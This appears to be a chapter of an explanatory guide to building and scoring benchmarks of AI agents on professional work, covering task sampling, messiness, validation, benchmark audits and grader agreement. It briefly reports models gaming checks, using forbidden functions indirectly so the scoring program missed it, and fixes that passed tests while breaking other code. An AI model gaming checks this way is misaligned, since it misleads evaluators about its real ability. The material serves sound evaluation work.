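Sun and colleagues based Agents' Last Exam on O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations. A language model screened its 1,016 entries for suitable digital work, which left 117 occupations. The team regrouped these into 51 fields by kind of work and added four for work too new to appear in O*NET. Experts then contributed projects they had already completed. The June 2026 version has 1,490 tasks, of which 323 were still awaiting quality control. By the team's count, GDPval covers only 16 of the 55 fields. Wide coverage helps find gaps in what agents can do,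 but it doesn't make the average score representative, because the number of tasks in each field wasn't set according to how much of that work the economy needs.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought work that freelancers had already done. Their main source was Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual projects. Each of the 240 projects comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The projects include 3D models, animated advertisements and floor plans, and took an average of 29 hours. A client's payment is better evidence that somebody wanted the work than an expert's assurance that a task is realistic. But clients give freelancers work that an outsider can do from a folder of files, so sampling from freelance projects misses jobs that depend on knowing the company.

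A frame can also be much larger if the tasks are simpler. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It included only text-based tasks that a language model could address.

Scores on all three large benchmarks have risen quickly. The recent figures below for GDPval come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), those for Agents' Last Exam from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and those for the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

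| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score at launch | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 (220 public) | Experts judge the work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 (150 public) | Full marks, mostly from automatic checks | 24.0% (Codex with GPT-5.5, June 2026) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, on a revised set of 122 tasks) |
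| Remote Labor Index | 240 (10 public) | A reasonable client would accept the work as equal to the professional's | 2.5% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

Better models account for only part of the improvement. On the Remote Labor Index, the newest models also had a stronger harness, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. On Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% on the revised tasks and 38.2% on what appears to be the earlier set, so the revision may account for some of the rise.

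The same benchmark can also produce very different headlines. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that agents can complete about one in four tasks on Agents' Last Exam, while the paper's abstract gives a pass rate below 1%. Both figures are correct. The first is the best system's result across all three difficulty tiers, and the second is the average across systems on the hardest tier, which has 38 tasks. Of the 15 combinations of model and harness in the main comparison, four passed one of these tasks each and eleven passed none, including the one with the best overall score. Sun and colleagues describe this tier as the hardest workflows, on which most agents score zero, so its average reflects how they sorted the tasks as much as agents' ability to do professional work.

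Even with a good frame, designers still have to decide how much help each task gives the agent. GDPval's requests average 337 words and explain what to do in detail. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses requests more like those a colleague would send. They average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, and come with about 20 and 26 files respectively, many of them irrelevant. The best system passes about 24% of attempts in each field. This is not directly comparable to the 74% on GDPval, because a DAYJOB attempt has to meet every criterion to pass, but it is a reason to doubt that a system with a high GDPval score would do as well on briefer requests.

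### What never gets into the test

Even with a perfect frame, developers discard many candidate tasks, and their reasons for doing so affect the score.

Developers want tasks that current models can nearly do, because such tasks show differences between models and give engineers something to improve. Sun and colleagues recommend their easiest tier, which leading agents can partly complete, for short-term competition between models. But newer models are likely to solve these tasks first, so scores on a benchmark full of them can rise from 20% to 80% in a year while models improve much less at the job as a whole.

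Other developers select for difficulty, which makes models look worse at first. Language models helped make the tasks harder in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. Selecting tasks that a model failed can also make it appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model passes each of 100 tasks half of the time. The developer runs it once and keeps the roughly 50 tasks that it failed. If the same model tries these again, it will pass about 25 of them, raising its score from 0% to 50%.

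Developers also leave out work that they can't grade. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories before they collected any projects. These included search engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and back-end development (the part of a website that users don't see), because evaluators couldn't easily assess it on a web-based platform. They also rejected projects that required talking to people. Brand and Burnham point out that the benchmark contains so much multimedia work because evaluators had to judge results by eye. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Agents' Last Exam would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original and nobody has to decide what would make a good game.

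This omission may cause benchmarks to overstate how well agents handle long work. Short software tasks often have a clear goal, such as making a failing program run. Projects that last weeks are more likely to be fuzzy, because part of the work is deciding what to build and when the result is good enough. If evaluators reject fuzzy tasks, the long tasks that remain will be unusually clear for their length. They may also suit models unusually well, because models tend to do better when they can check their own progress, for example by running tests and trying again until the tests pass. An agent that completes a clear 20-hour task might therefore fail a typical 20-hour project.

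The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown because benchmarks leave out the tasks that would reveal it. METR's finding that agents do worse under holistic scoring supports the argument, as does the common impression that models struggle more with tasks that people grade by hand. The argument is weaker when the agent can't see the checks, since a hidden reference ledger doesn't help the agent work out whether to deduct the credit.

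Making the tasks longer would not necessarily solve the problem. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took professionals longer. Some of the long projects take people hours because they involve many small details, but they may not require difficult decisions.

### Collecting tasks from work in progress

Grading keeps fuzzy tasks out of benchmarks mainly because it takes so much expert time. An outside expert has to understand the project before judging the result, and has to judge each new agent's attempt. Someone who has just done the same work can judge an attempt much faster, so evaluators could collect tasks from work engineers are already doing.

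Before starting a piece of work, an engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what they want to achieve. They do the work as usual and save the finished version. A language model then expands the rough note into instructions that an agent can follow and drafts grading criteria for a second model. The engineer checks that the criteria make sense. An agent then starts from the first copy, and either the second model or the engineer grades the result. The engineer can grade it by asking whether they would have accepted the agent's version in place of their own.

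Having the engineer judge attempts might be practical. Suppose that judging one attempt takes 5% of the time it took to create the task, or half an hour for a ten-hour task. If the evaluator is willing to spend as much time on grading over the life of the task as a person would spend doing it once, the engineer can judge 20 attempts. Clear failures take less time than this and borderline attempts take more. The 5% figure is a guess, and nobody has yet shown that it holds across many engineers and projects. A reliable model grader would remove most of this work.

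The proposal has limits, which its proponents concede. Criteria that a model can apply are difficult to write and still take human attention. Strategy documents and exploratory research may be hard to grade with either written criteria or quick human judgment, so the fuzziest work would still be missing. A partial remedy is to give the agent a large project with a fairly clear goal that requires it to set priorities and manage limited resources. Such projects would test some fuzzy skills indirectly, but they are expensive to run. If long projects can test these skills indirectly, ordinary long benchmarks may also capture more of them than critics of those benchmarks suggest.

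Another difficulty is that the model writes the full instructions after the engineer has finished the work and made the difficult decisions. If the instructions include those decisions, the agent no longer has to make them, and the task loses much of its fuzziness. The evaluator should compare the instructions with the engineer's original note and remove anything the engineer learned only by doing the work. Engineers may also mark down a good solution because it differs from their own, so a second person should judge some of the attempts.

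The wholesaler can use the same method. Before each month end, the clerk saves a copy of the mailbox, invoice folder and ledger, along with the finance manager's unedited request. Afterwards, she notes which decisions were difficult and which documents settled them. One company has only 12 month ends a year, so the evaluator recruits three other wholesalers and rebuilds older months from their archives. The evaluator sorts the cases with the grid, then draws 12 ordinary month ends and 12 with a rare, costly problem (illustrative numbers). The evaluator keeps hard-to-grade cases in the draw and budgets for an accountant to judge them.

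## Building tasks that keep the difficulties of real work

The evaluator now has to turn 24 month ends into tasks for an agent, and can easily lose the difficult parts in doing so. Tidying the mailbox, spelling out the request and letting the agent undo every mistake would make the task much easier than the clerk's job, even though it still contains invoices and a ledger. But if the evaluator leaves in every gap and ambiguity, the task may be impossible for anyone to pass.

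### Sixteen ways in which work can be messy

METR's messiness factors are a useful checklist of the difficulties a task can leave out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's paper on time horizons, turns each factor into a yes-or-no question about a task. The table groups the sixteen factors and gives an example of each group from the supplier accounts.

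| Group | Factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | It is hard to return to the starting state; an irreversible mistake is fairly likely | Closing March in the accounting software locks its entries for good |
| Resources | Success depends on careful use of something limited | A supplier's office will resend only two missing documents |
| Feedback and information | There is no easy way to check the answer; it is hard to tell what caused a change; the agent has to find out things it could not know beforehand | The ledger total changes after a correction, but a colleague was also making entries |
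| Other actors | The environment changes by itself; several people or processes need coordinating in real time; opponents exploit weaknesses | A supplier adds a late fee whenever nobody disputes it |
| Specification | Part of the scoring is hidden; the result has to serve an unstated purpose; scoring is not fully automatic | The manager wants a list of open items that is short and complete, but doesn't say which matters more |
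| Origin and novelty | The task comes from real work; the situation is unusual; the agent has to modify its own tools; the agent has to improve itself permanently | Two suppliers merge in mid-month and both keep sending statements |

Some definitions are stricter than these short descriptions suggest. To judge whether a task allows irreversible mistakes, raters imagine someone who knows the field but is weaker than 80% of their peers. The factor applies if this person has more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers their best possible score. Hidden scoring counts only if it leaves the agent unsure what to do.

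Kwa and colleagues also read records of failed runs and found that agents struggled when they lacked feedback or had to look for information. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function, and every test of the function had a cost. In another task, agents guessed how a piece of software worked and opened its documentation only after an error. Similarly, the model that misjudged the law firm's fees in APEX-Accounting did so because it never opened the document that explained them.

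To measure the effect of messiness, two contractors and a researcher labelled tasks from two of METR's collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. They checked each task against 16 messiness factors and gave it one point for every factor that applied. The 97 HCAST tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between a minute and 30 hours. The seven RE-Bench tasks are machine learning research tasks of eight hours each. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

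Messy tasks also tend to be long, so the team compared each task's success rate with the rate its length would predict. On HCAST, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, so a task with a score of 6 would be about 24 points below an equally long task with a score of 3. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

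The trend in success rates looked much the same for messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had levelled off.

Even the messier group of tasks is clean by the standards of most jobs, so the results don't show that agents are improving at the same pace on really messy work. A program scores every task, no task involves working with other autonomous agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. The study therefore provides little or no evidence about several of the difficulties it lists. Its estimate that each factor lowers the success rate by 8 points also can't hold for much messier tasks. At that rate, the predicted success rate for a research paper with a messiness score of 12 would be about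 70 points below that of a task of average messiness, which would put many predictions below zero.

The estimate may also be too high. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they expected them to affect the performance of the models of the time. That choice could exaggerate the effect and make the estimate a poorer guide to newer models.

### Looking like the job and demanding its decisions

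No evaluator can reproduce everything about a workplace. Researchers who study simulations distinguish physical fidelity (how closely a simulation looks and feels like the real thing) from psychological or functional fidelity (whether it requires the same judgments and actions).

Physical fidelity often matters less than people expect. In 2002, Edward Matsumoto and colleagues taught medical students to remove a stone from the tube between the kidney and the bladder. One group practised on a realistic model that cost about $3,700, and another on a model made from a cup, latex and two drinking straws, which cost about $20. The two groups did about equally well when tested, and both did better than students who had only received instruction. Geoff Norman and colleagues reviewed 24 such comparisons in 2012 and found that the more realistic simulator seldom had a significant advantage.

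Those studies were about training, but a 1990 experiment by Stephan Motowidlo and colleagues found something similar for hiring tests. They gave managers written descriptions of difficult situations at work and asked them which response they would choose. Although the test did not resemble a manager's daily work, the answers correlated with supervisors' ratings, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.37.

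For the supplier accounts, this suggests spending less effort on copying the accounting software's menus and more on preserving the evidence behind each decision. If the evaluator deletes the sales representative's email about the damaged goods, the environment looks almost the same, but the agent no longer has to decide whether a promised credit counts.

Superficial changes can still affect models, sometimes in the opposite way from people. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and made the question less specific about where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", while the document used the name "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and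 guessed. When the question omitted the phrase, the model searched more broadly. This was only one task, but evaluators should try each change on both people and agents before assuming it makes a task harder.

### How much to tell the agent, and what to simulate

The evaluator has to decide how much the agent knows about the company when it starts. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters, using a handful of repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Three models failed it in about 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project.

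A month-end task with no background material therefore tests something like a capable temp's first day. The wholesaler would presumably give the agent the company's procedures and last month's accounts, as it would a new clerk, so the evaluator should include them. The evaluator should leave out the clerk's notes on this month's difficult decisions, because they contain the answers. The evaluator can also leave out her rule never to deduct a credit on a sales representative's word, since a competent accountant would know it. But if the company had agreed to accept emailed credits from one trusted supplier, the folder would have to include a document recording this, because no outsider could guess it.

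Real clerks can also ask questions. In AA-Briefcase, the agent cannot contact anyone during a task, so Artificial Analysis tells it to record its assumptions instead. This makes runs easier to compare, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent knows when to ask. Other benchmarks simulate someone for the agent to talk to. In 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, which Artificial Analysis also runs, the agent must work with a simulated customer to fix a technical problem.

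A language model can play a colleague and respond to almost anything, but it may volunteer the answer, contradict itself, or be more patient than a busy colleague would be. A fixed script is more consistent but can't answer questions that its writer didn't foresee. One compromise is to give the model a short list of facts that the colleague remembers, tell it to reveal a fact only when the agent asks about it, and check the conversations afterwards for leaks.

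The evaluator also has to decide whether anything changes during the work. If a late invoice arrives after 20 minutes, a fast agent may finish before then and face an easier task than a slow one. It is fairer to have the invoice arrive after a particular action, such as the agent's first correction to the ledger.

Changes over several weeks are harder to handle. An error in the March accounts carries over into April, so two agents that did different work in March no longer face the same April task. AA-Briefcase avoids this by running each task separately. When a later task depends on earlier work, it can give every model the same reference files. This makes the scores comparable, but an agent never has to deal with its own mistakes from earlier tasks. In DeliverBench, agents build on their own earlier files, so their mistakes do carry over, but their scores are less comparable.

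Finally, instructions can be so vague that failing the task is no evidence of inability. A requirement is fair if a competent person with the same materials would work it out, or notice that it was unclear and say so. For example, an accountant who reads "correct the clear errors" will reverse a duplicate invoice. But the accountant couldn't know that the manager wants open items sorted by supplier number unless last month's list is sorted that way.

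It is sometimes hard to tell whether a task is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from public Python projects. The agent gets a user's report of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. One report mentioned an error with negative hours, but the tests also checked negative minutes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, counted this task as flawed because they were deliberately strict, though a careful engineer might well have fixed both errors.

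The evaluator can decide whether to keep an unstated requirement by giving the instructions to several professionals. If nearly all of them meet the requirement, it can stay. If they reach different but defensible results, the grader should accept all of them, or the evaluator should put the missing information somewhere the agent can find it.

### AA-Briefcase and the cost of scattered information

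AA-Briefcase tests agents on projects with large numbers of files that often contradict each other. Its 91 tasks belong to four multi-week projects in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy industry strategy. Artificial Analysis developed them with professionals from companies such as Google and McKinsey. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including collections of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the material is real, some is altered and some is invented. The agent has no internet access and must produce finished files, such as a financial model or a board presentation.

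Graders check each result against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare it with another model's work on the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The main score combines all three judgments into an Elo rating, which ranks models by their results against one another, as in chess. Good presentation can therefore raise a model's rating even if its figures are wrong, although graders should catch the error when they apply the rubric.

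One criterion in *AA Briefcase Lite*, the public sample, concerns how a market divides into sales channels. The agent needs information from both an interview with an industry expert and three days of Slack messages to get it right. The agent fails if it groups food service with industrial customers, or if it puts retail's share well below 65% or above 80%.

Artificial Analysis recorded the smallest set of files needed to meet each criterion, which makes it possible to estimate how much scattered information lowers scores. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the instructions, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Scores fell more for weaker models. Some of this drop may be due to harder reasoning, which a criterion that draws on five documents probably also requires. Even the strongest models missed almost half of the criteria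 that required only the instructions, so better search alone would not solve the tasks.

The types of errors change as models improve. Weaker models more often overlook relevant files, submit something unusable or submit nothing. Stronger models usually deliver the work but miss some requirements, including ones that appear only in the source files. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors remain common at every level. These comparisons are based on shares of each group's failures, so a type of error can make up a larger share among strong models just because they make fewer errors of other kinds.

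At launch, the best model completed only 3% of tasks in full, which fits this pattern of mostly complete work with gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 took the lead a month later, it gained mainly on the rubric and the quality of its analysis. That suggests progress on substance as well as polish.

AA-Briefcase tests how well agents work with scattered sources, but its graders can't see the original files. They see the agent's work and the rubric, and they are told not to fail a criterion merely because they can't check a cited source, so they may accept a convincing reference to a document that doesn't support the claim.

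### Checking the tasks

Tasks this complicated will contain mistakes, and the evaluator should look for them before relying on any scores.

A second accountant should complete each month-end task using only the files given to the agent. If the resulting ledger differs from the reference ledger, one of the accountants has made a mistake or the files support more than one answer. This is how the APEX-Accounting team found the task it had to revise.

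The evaluator should also try to pass without doing the work. They can submit the ledger unchanged, add one unexplained entry that makes the balances agree, or list every supplier as an open item. They should also search the environment for a finished ledger they could submit, such as one left in a backup folder. If any of these attempts passes, the task or the grader needs fixing. Automatic checks are easy to get around in ways their designers didn't foresee. One RE-Bench task forbids certain programming functions, and Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways the scoring program couldn't detect.

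An agent can also pass because it saw the answer in training. The evaluator can test for this by giving it the instructions without the files. If it still produces the right figures, that strongly suggests it has seen the answer, though failure doesn't prove that the task is new to the model. Public material carries the greatest risk. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified draws on only twelve popular software projects, with nearly half of the tasks from one project and half of the problems dating from 2020 or earlier. Models have probably trained on the code and perhaps on the repairs. The wholesalers' accounts have never been public, but the evaluator still has to make sure that the model's developer won't train on them.

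People should try the tasks under the same conditions as the agent. Kwa and colleagues made sure that at least one person had completed each of their tasks. They wrote 71 tasks that take only seconds, then dropped five because more than one person had failed them. Trials also show how people spend their time. In a sample of recordings, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

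The evaluator should ask why someone failed a task before dropping it, because people also give up on sound tasks when they are bored or lack the right expertise. Removing every task that people fail would leave an easy test.

The last check comes after the first agents have run. If none of them solves a task, the task may be very difficult or impossible, so someone should read the failed attempts and decide whether a reasonable solution would have passed.

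### What audits have found

SWE-bench Verified was checked more thoroughly than most benchmarks. Three people reviewed each candidate task, and the review removed more than two thirds of them. Brand and Denain later found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems in mid-2025 had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 to be invalid. If the rest are invalid at the same rate, the invalid tasks in this group make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying that rate to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raises the estimate to 10%. Brand and Denain concluded that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

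OpenAI published a more worrying audit in February 2026, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. This means at least about 16% of the whole benchmark (0.594 × 0.276) is flawed, even if every task outside the audit is sound.

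The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the reviewers chose different tasks and may have applied different standards. Neither team drew a random sample, so neither result gives the error rate for the whole benchmark. But 16% is large enough to change how people should read the scores. A system that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84% if the flawed tests rejected all its solutions to those tasks. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score may reflect luck in matching what the tests expect, or familiarity with the original repair.

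OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Flawed tests lower scores and familiarity with the problems raises them, so adding 16 points to a score is not enough to correct it.

A benchmark can contain errors even when its problems have definite answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update to Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Very hard tasks are especially prone to errors because few people can check them, and when an answer key is wrong, it is easy to assume that the problem is beyond current models.

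Reviewing only the failures finds tests that are too strict but misses tests that are too lenient. Brand and Denain cite research in which model-written fixes passed the SWE-bench tests but broke something else. The evaluator should therefore also review a random sample of passes by the same standard, because otherwise every round of corrections will raise the scores.

For the supplier accounts, the evaluator writes a request of about 60 words and provides the company's procedures, the previous month's accounts and a mailbox of 900 messages (all numbers illustrative). A simulated buyer answers one question, using a list of facts. In 6 of the 24 month-end tasks, a late invoice arrives after the agent's first correction. The agent can close the month but can't reopen it. When a second accountant solves all 24 tasks, two turn out to allow more than one treatment of a disputed delivery. The evaluator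 keeps both tasks and changes the grader to accept either treatment, as long as the agent lists the dispute as open.

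## Scoring work that has no answer key

A program can check whether the agent's ledger has the right entries, but not whether the finance manager should sign the accounts. Evaluators have four main ways to score work like this, and the table shows how each would apply to the supplier accounts.

| Method | What the grader does | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Compares the final ledger with a reference ledger | A confusing note to the manager; a correct treatment that nobody foresaw | Writing and testing the program, after which each run costs almost nothing to score |
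| Rubric | Marks each item on a list as met or not met | Anything missing from the list | Experts' time to write the list, then a person or model to apply it to every run |
| Blind comparison | An accountant sees the agent's accounts and a clerk's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better set | Whether either set is good enough | A professional's finished work for every task, and an expert for every comparison |
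| Fitness for use | A finance manager decides whether she would sign | The reason for a failure, unless she explains it | An expert's time for every run |

Algorithmic scoring is scoring by a fixed program. A rubric falls between algorithmic scoring and holistic scoring (the last row of the table), because the evaluator decides in advance which items count but someone still has to judge each one.

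Experts often find it easier to say which of two pieces of work is better than whether one is good enough. But the result of a blind comparison, the method GDPval uses, depends on the professional's work as much as the agent's. If the clerk's accounts were poor that month, the agent's could win even if nobody should sign them. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), an expert compared pairs of websites that agents had built from design files. The expert gave only 60% of the winners a passing grade, and a site could pass even if it still needed a round of engineering work.

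### All of the criteria or most of them

Suppose a rubric for the supplier accounts has ten criteria, and two agents each attempt ten month ends. Agent A meets nine criteria every time but always deducts a credit the supplier hasn't issued. Agent B meets all ten criteria on six of the month ends but stops halfway through the other four, having met five.

| | Share of criteria met | Runs with all criteria met |
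|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 0% |
| Agent B | 80% | 60% |

Agent A is ahead on one measure, but by the other it has never produced a correct set of accounts. The wholesaler would probably prefer Agent B, because the manager could sign six months of its accounts and would easily notice the unfinished ones. But if she knew about Agent A's habit, she could check the credits herself and use the rest of its work.

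Real benchmarks show similar differences. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long web-browsing tasks, each scored on about six criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the criteria on average and met all of them on 44.5% of tasks. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, were 38.4% and 10.5%.

Requiring an agent to meet every criterion makes its score depend on the length of the rubric. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it will meet all the criteria in a 10-item rubric 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but in a 50-item rubric only 0.5% of the time. DAYJOB's rubrics typically have about 50 criteria. When Finley and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, the pass rate of the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, rose from about 24% in each field to 37.8% in healthcare and 32.9% in finance. When they required only 90% of the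 criteria, the model's pass rate rose to 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. The ranking of models changed much less than the scores did, and the same model led under every rule.

Relaxing the rule has its own risk, because DAYJOB gives every criterion equal weight. In one task, the agent must decide whether a fund's reports can go to a client. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, which overstates the fund's position by about $25.7 million. An agent could find the error but agree to release the reports before anyone corrects the price. It would miss only one of 20 criteria and pass at a 95% threshold, even though its advice was wrong.

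Evaluators can give important criteria more weight or make them compulsory. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026), a benchmark of financial documents, weights criteria from 1 to 5 and deducts points for catastrophic errors. Documents written by professionals scored an average of 73.7 out of 100. Before requiring an agent to meet every criterion, evaluators should check that good professional work would pass.

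### Passing the tests and passing review

Open-source software projects are a good place to compare algorithmic and holistic scoring because they have both automatic tests and maintainers who decide which changes to accept.

METR's *Research Update* made this comparison on 18 problems from two large projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed code changes) and found none that a project could accept without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that fixing each of these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third as long as the original work. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and METR later advised readers not to take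 the exact numbers too seriously.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models. Maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because they had not been told to write any.

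Maintainers' decisions can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated this as the highest rate an agent could be expected to reach and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. For example, an agent with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents' scores on the automatic tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. Some rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the problem.

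The unadjusted gap is too harsh on the agents, since even the human patches would show a gap of 32 points. The adjusted one rests on an assumption that may be wrong, namely that maintainers make the same mistakes with human and AI patches. If they accept a share *a* of good patches and a share *b* of bad ones, then:

share of good patches = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

METR's division assumes *b* is zero and *a* is 68% for both kinds of patch. But if maintainers also accept one in ten bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% means about 41% of the patches are good, rather than 50%. If they accept no bad patches and only 55% of good AI patches, about 62% are good.

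METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects, or guessed from the style that other patches came from an AI. Maintainers may also have rejected some human patches for good reason, for example because a project's standards had risen since it accepted them. 47 patches are also too few to measure the 68% precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty.

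METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. When it had maintainers review failed patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one task. That is reassuring, given that OpenAI found flawed tests in the same benchmark, but METR did not choose these patches at random.

METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had a single attempt, without the chance to revise after review that human developers usually get, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The study used one harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old.

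The study gives even weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. The agents' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points less per year than their test scores. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the trend went the other way. The size of the gap is better supported, since the gap appeared in all three projects.

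### Agreement beyond chance

Because graders are inconsistent, evaluators need to measure how often two graders agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they give the same verdict, but it can be misleading. If an agent fails 95% of its attempts to close a company's monthly accounts, a grader that fails every attempt without reading the accounts will agree with a careful accountant 95% of the time.

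Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the example above, the grader that fails everything has a kappa of 0.

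*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, compares a model judge's verdicts with people's:

| | People say correct | People say incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge says incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the people agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of answers. By chance, both would mark 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of answers correct and 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6% incorrect, so the expected agreement is 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.74. Two people who rated answers independently reached a kappa of 0.88, so the judge was a somewhat worse substitute for a second person than the 88.3% agreement suggests.

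Kappa can also be much lower than percent agreement. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, a model judge agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items, but kappa was only 0.589.

Kappa doesn't show which way the errors go. In the table above, the judge rejects many answers that people accept but rarely does the opposite, so it gives the model a score of 62% where people give it 72%. An evaluator can correct for this in the same way as for the maintainers. This judge accepts 85% of the answers that people call correct and 3.2% of those they call incorrect. If it passes half of another model's answers, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032), or about 57%. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers.

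### How well model judges do

Many benchmarks now use language models as judges, because they can apply long rubrics to thousands of runs. DAYJOB's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is unusually thorough. It opens the finished files, recalculates figures and cites evidence for its verdict on each criterion. But Finley and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. Such a comparison could also have shown whether the judge, an Anthropic model, favours the Anthropic model that leads the ranking.

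Some benchmarks report instead that several model judges agree with one another. In LH-Bench, three models used records of 92 runs to score how agents went about building websites. The average kappa between the models was 0.60 when they used four rubrics written by experienced engineers and 0.46 when they used eight written by a language model. Gupta and Chandwani conclude that expert guidance makes judges more reliable. This is plausible, but the rubrics also differed in number and content, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

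Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. On individual runs, the kappa between LH-Bench's model judges and a human expert was only 0.08 for the finished websites and 0.06 for how the agents worked. The judges and the expert did agree on which of the three main agents was worst, so the judges may be useful for broad rankings even though they're unreliable on single runs. There was only one expert, whose preferences may account for some of the disagreement.

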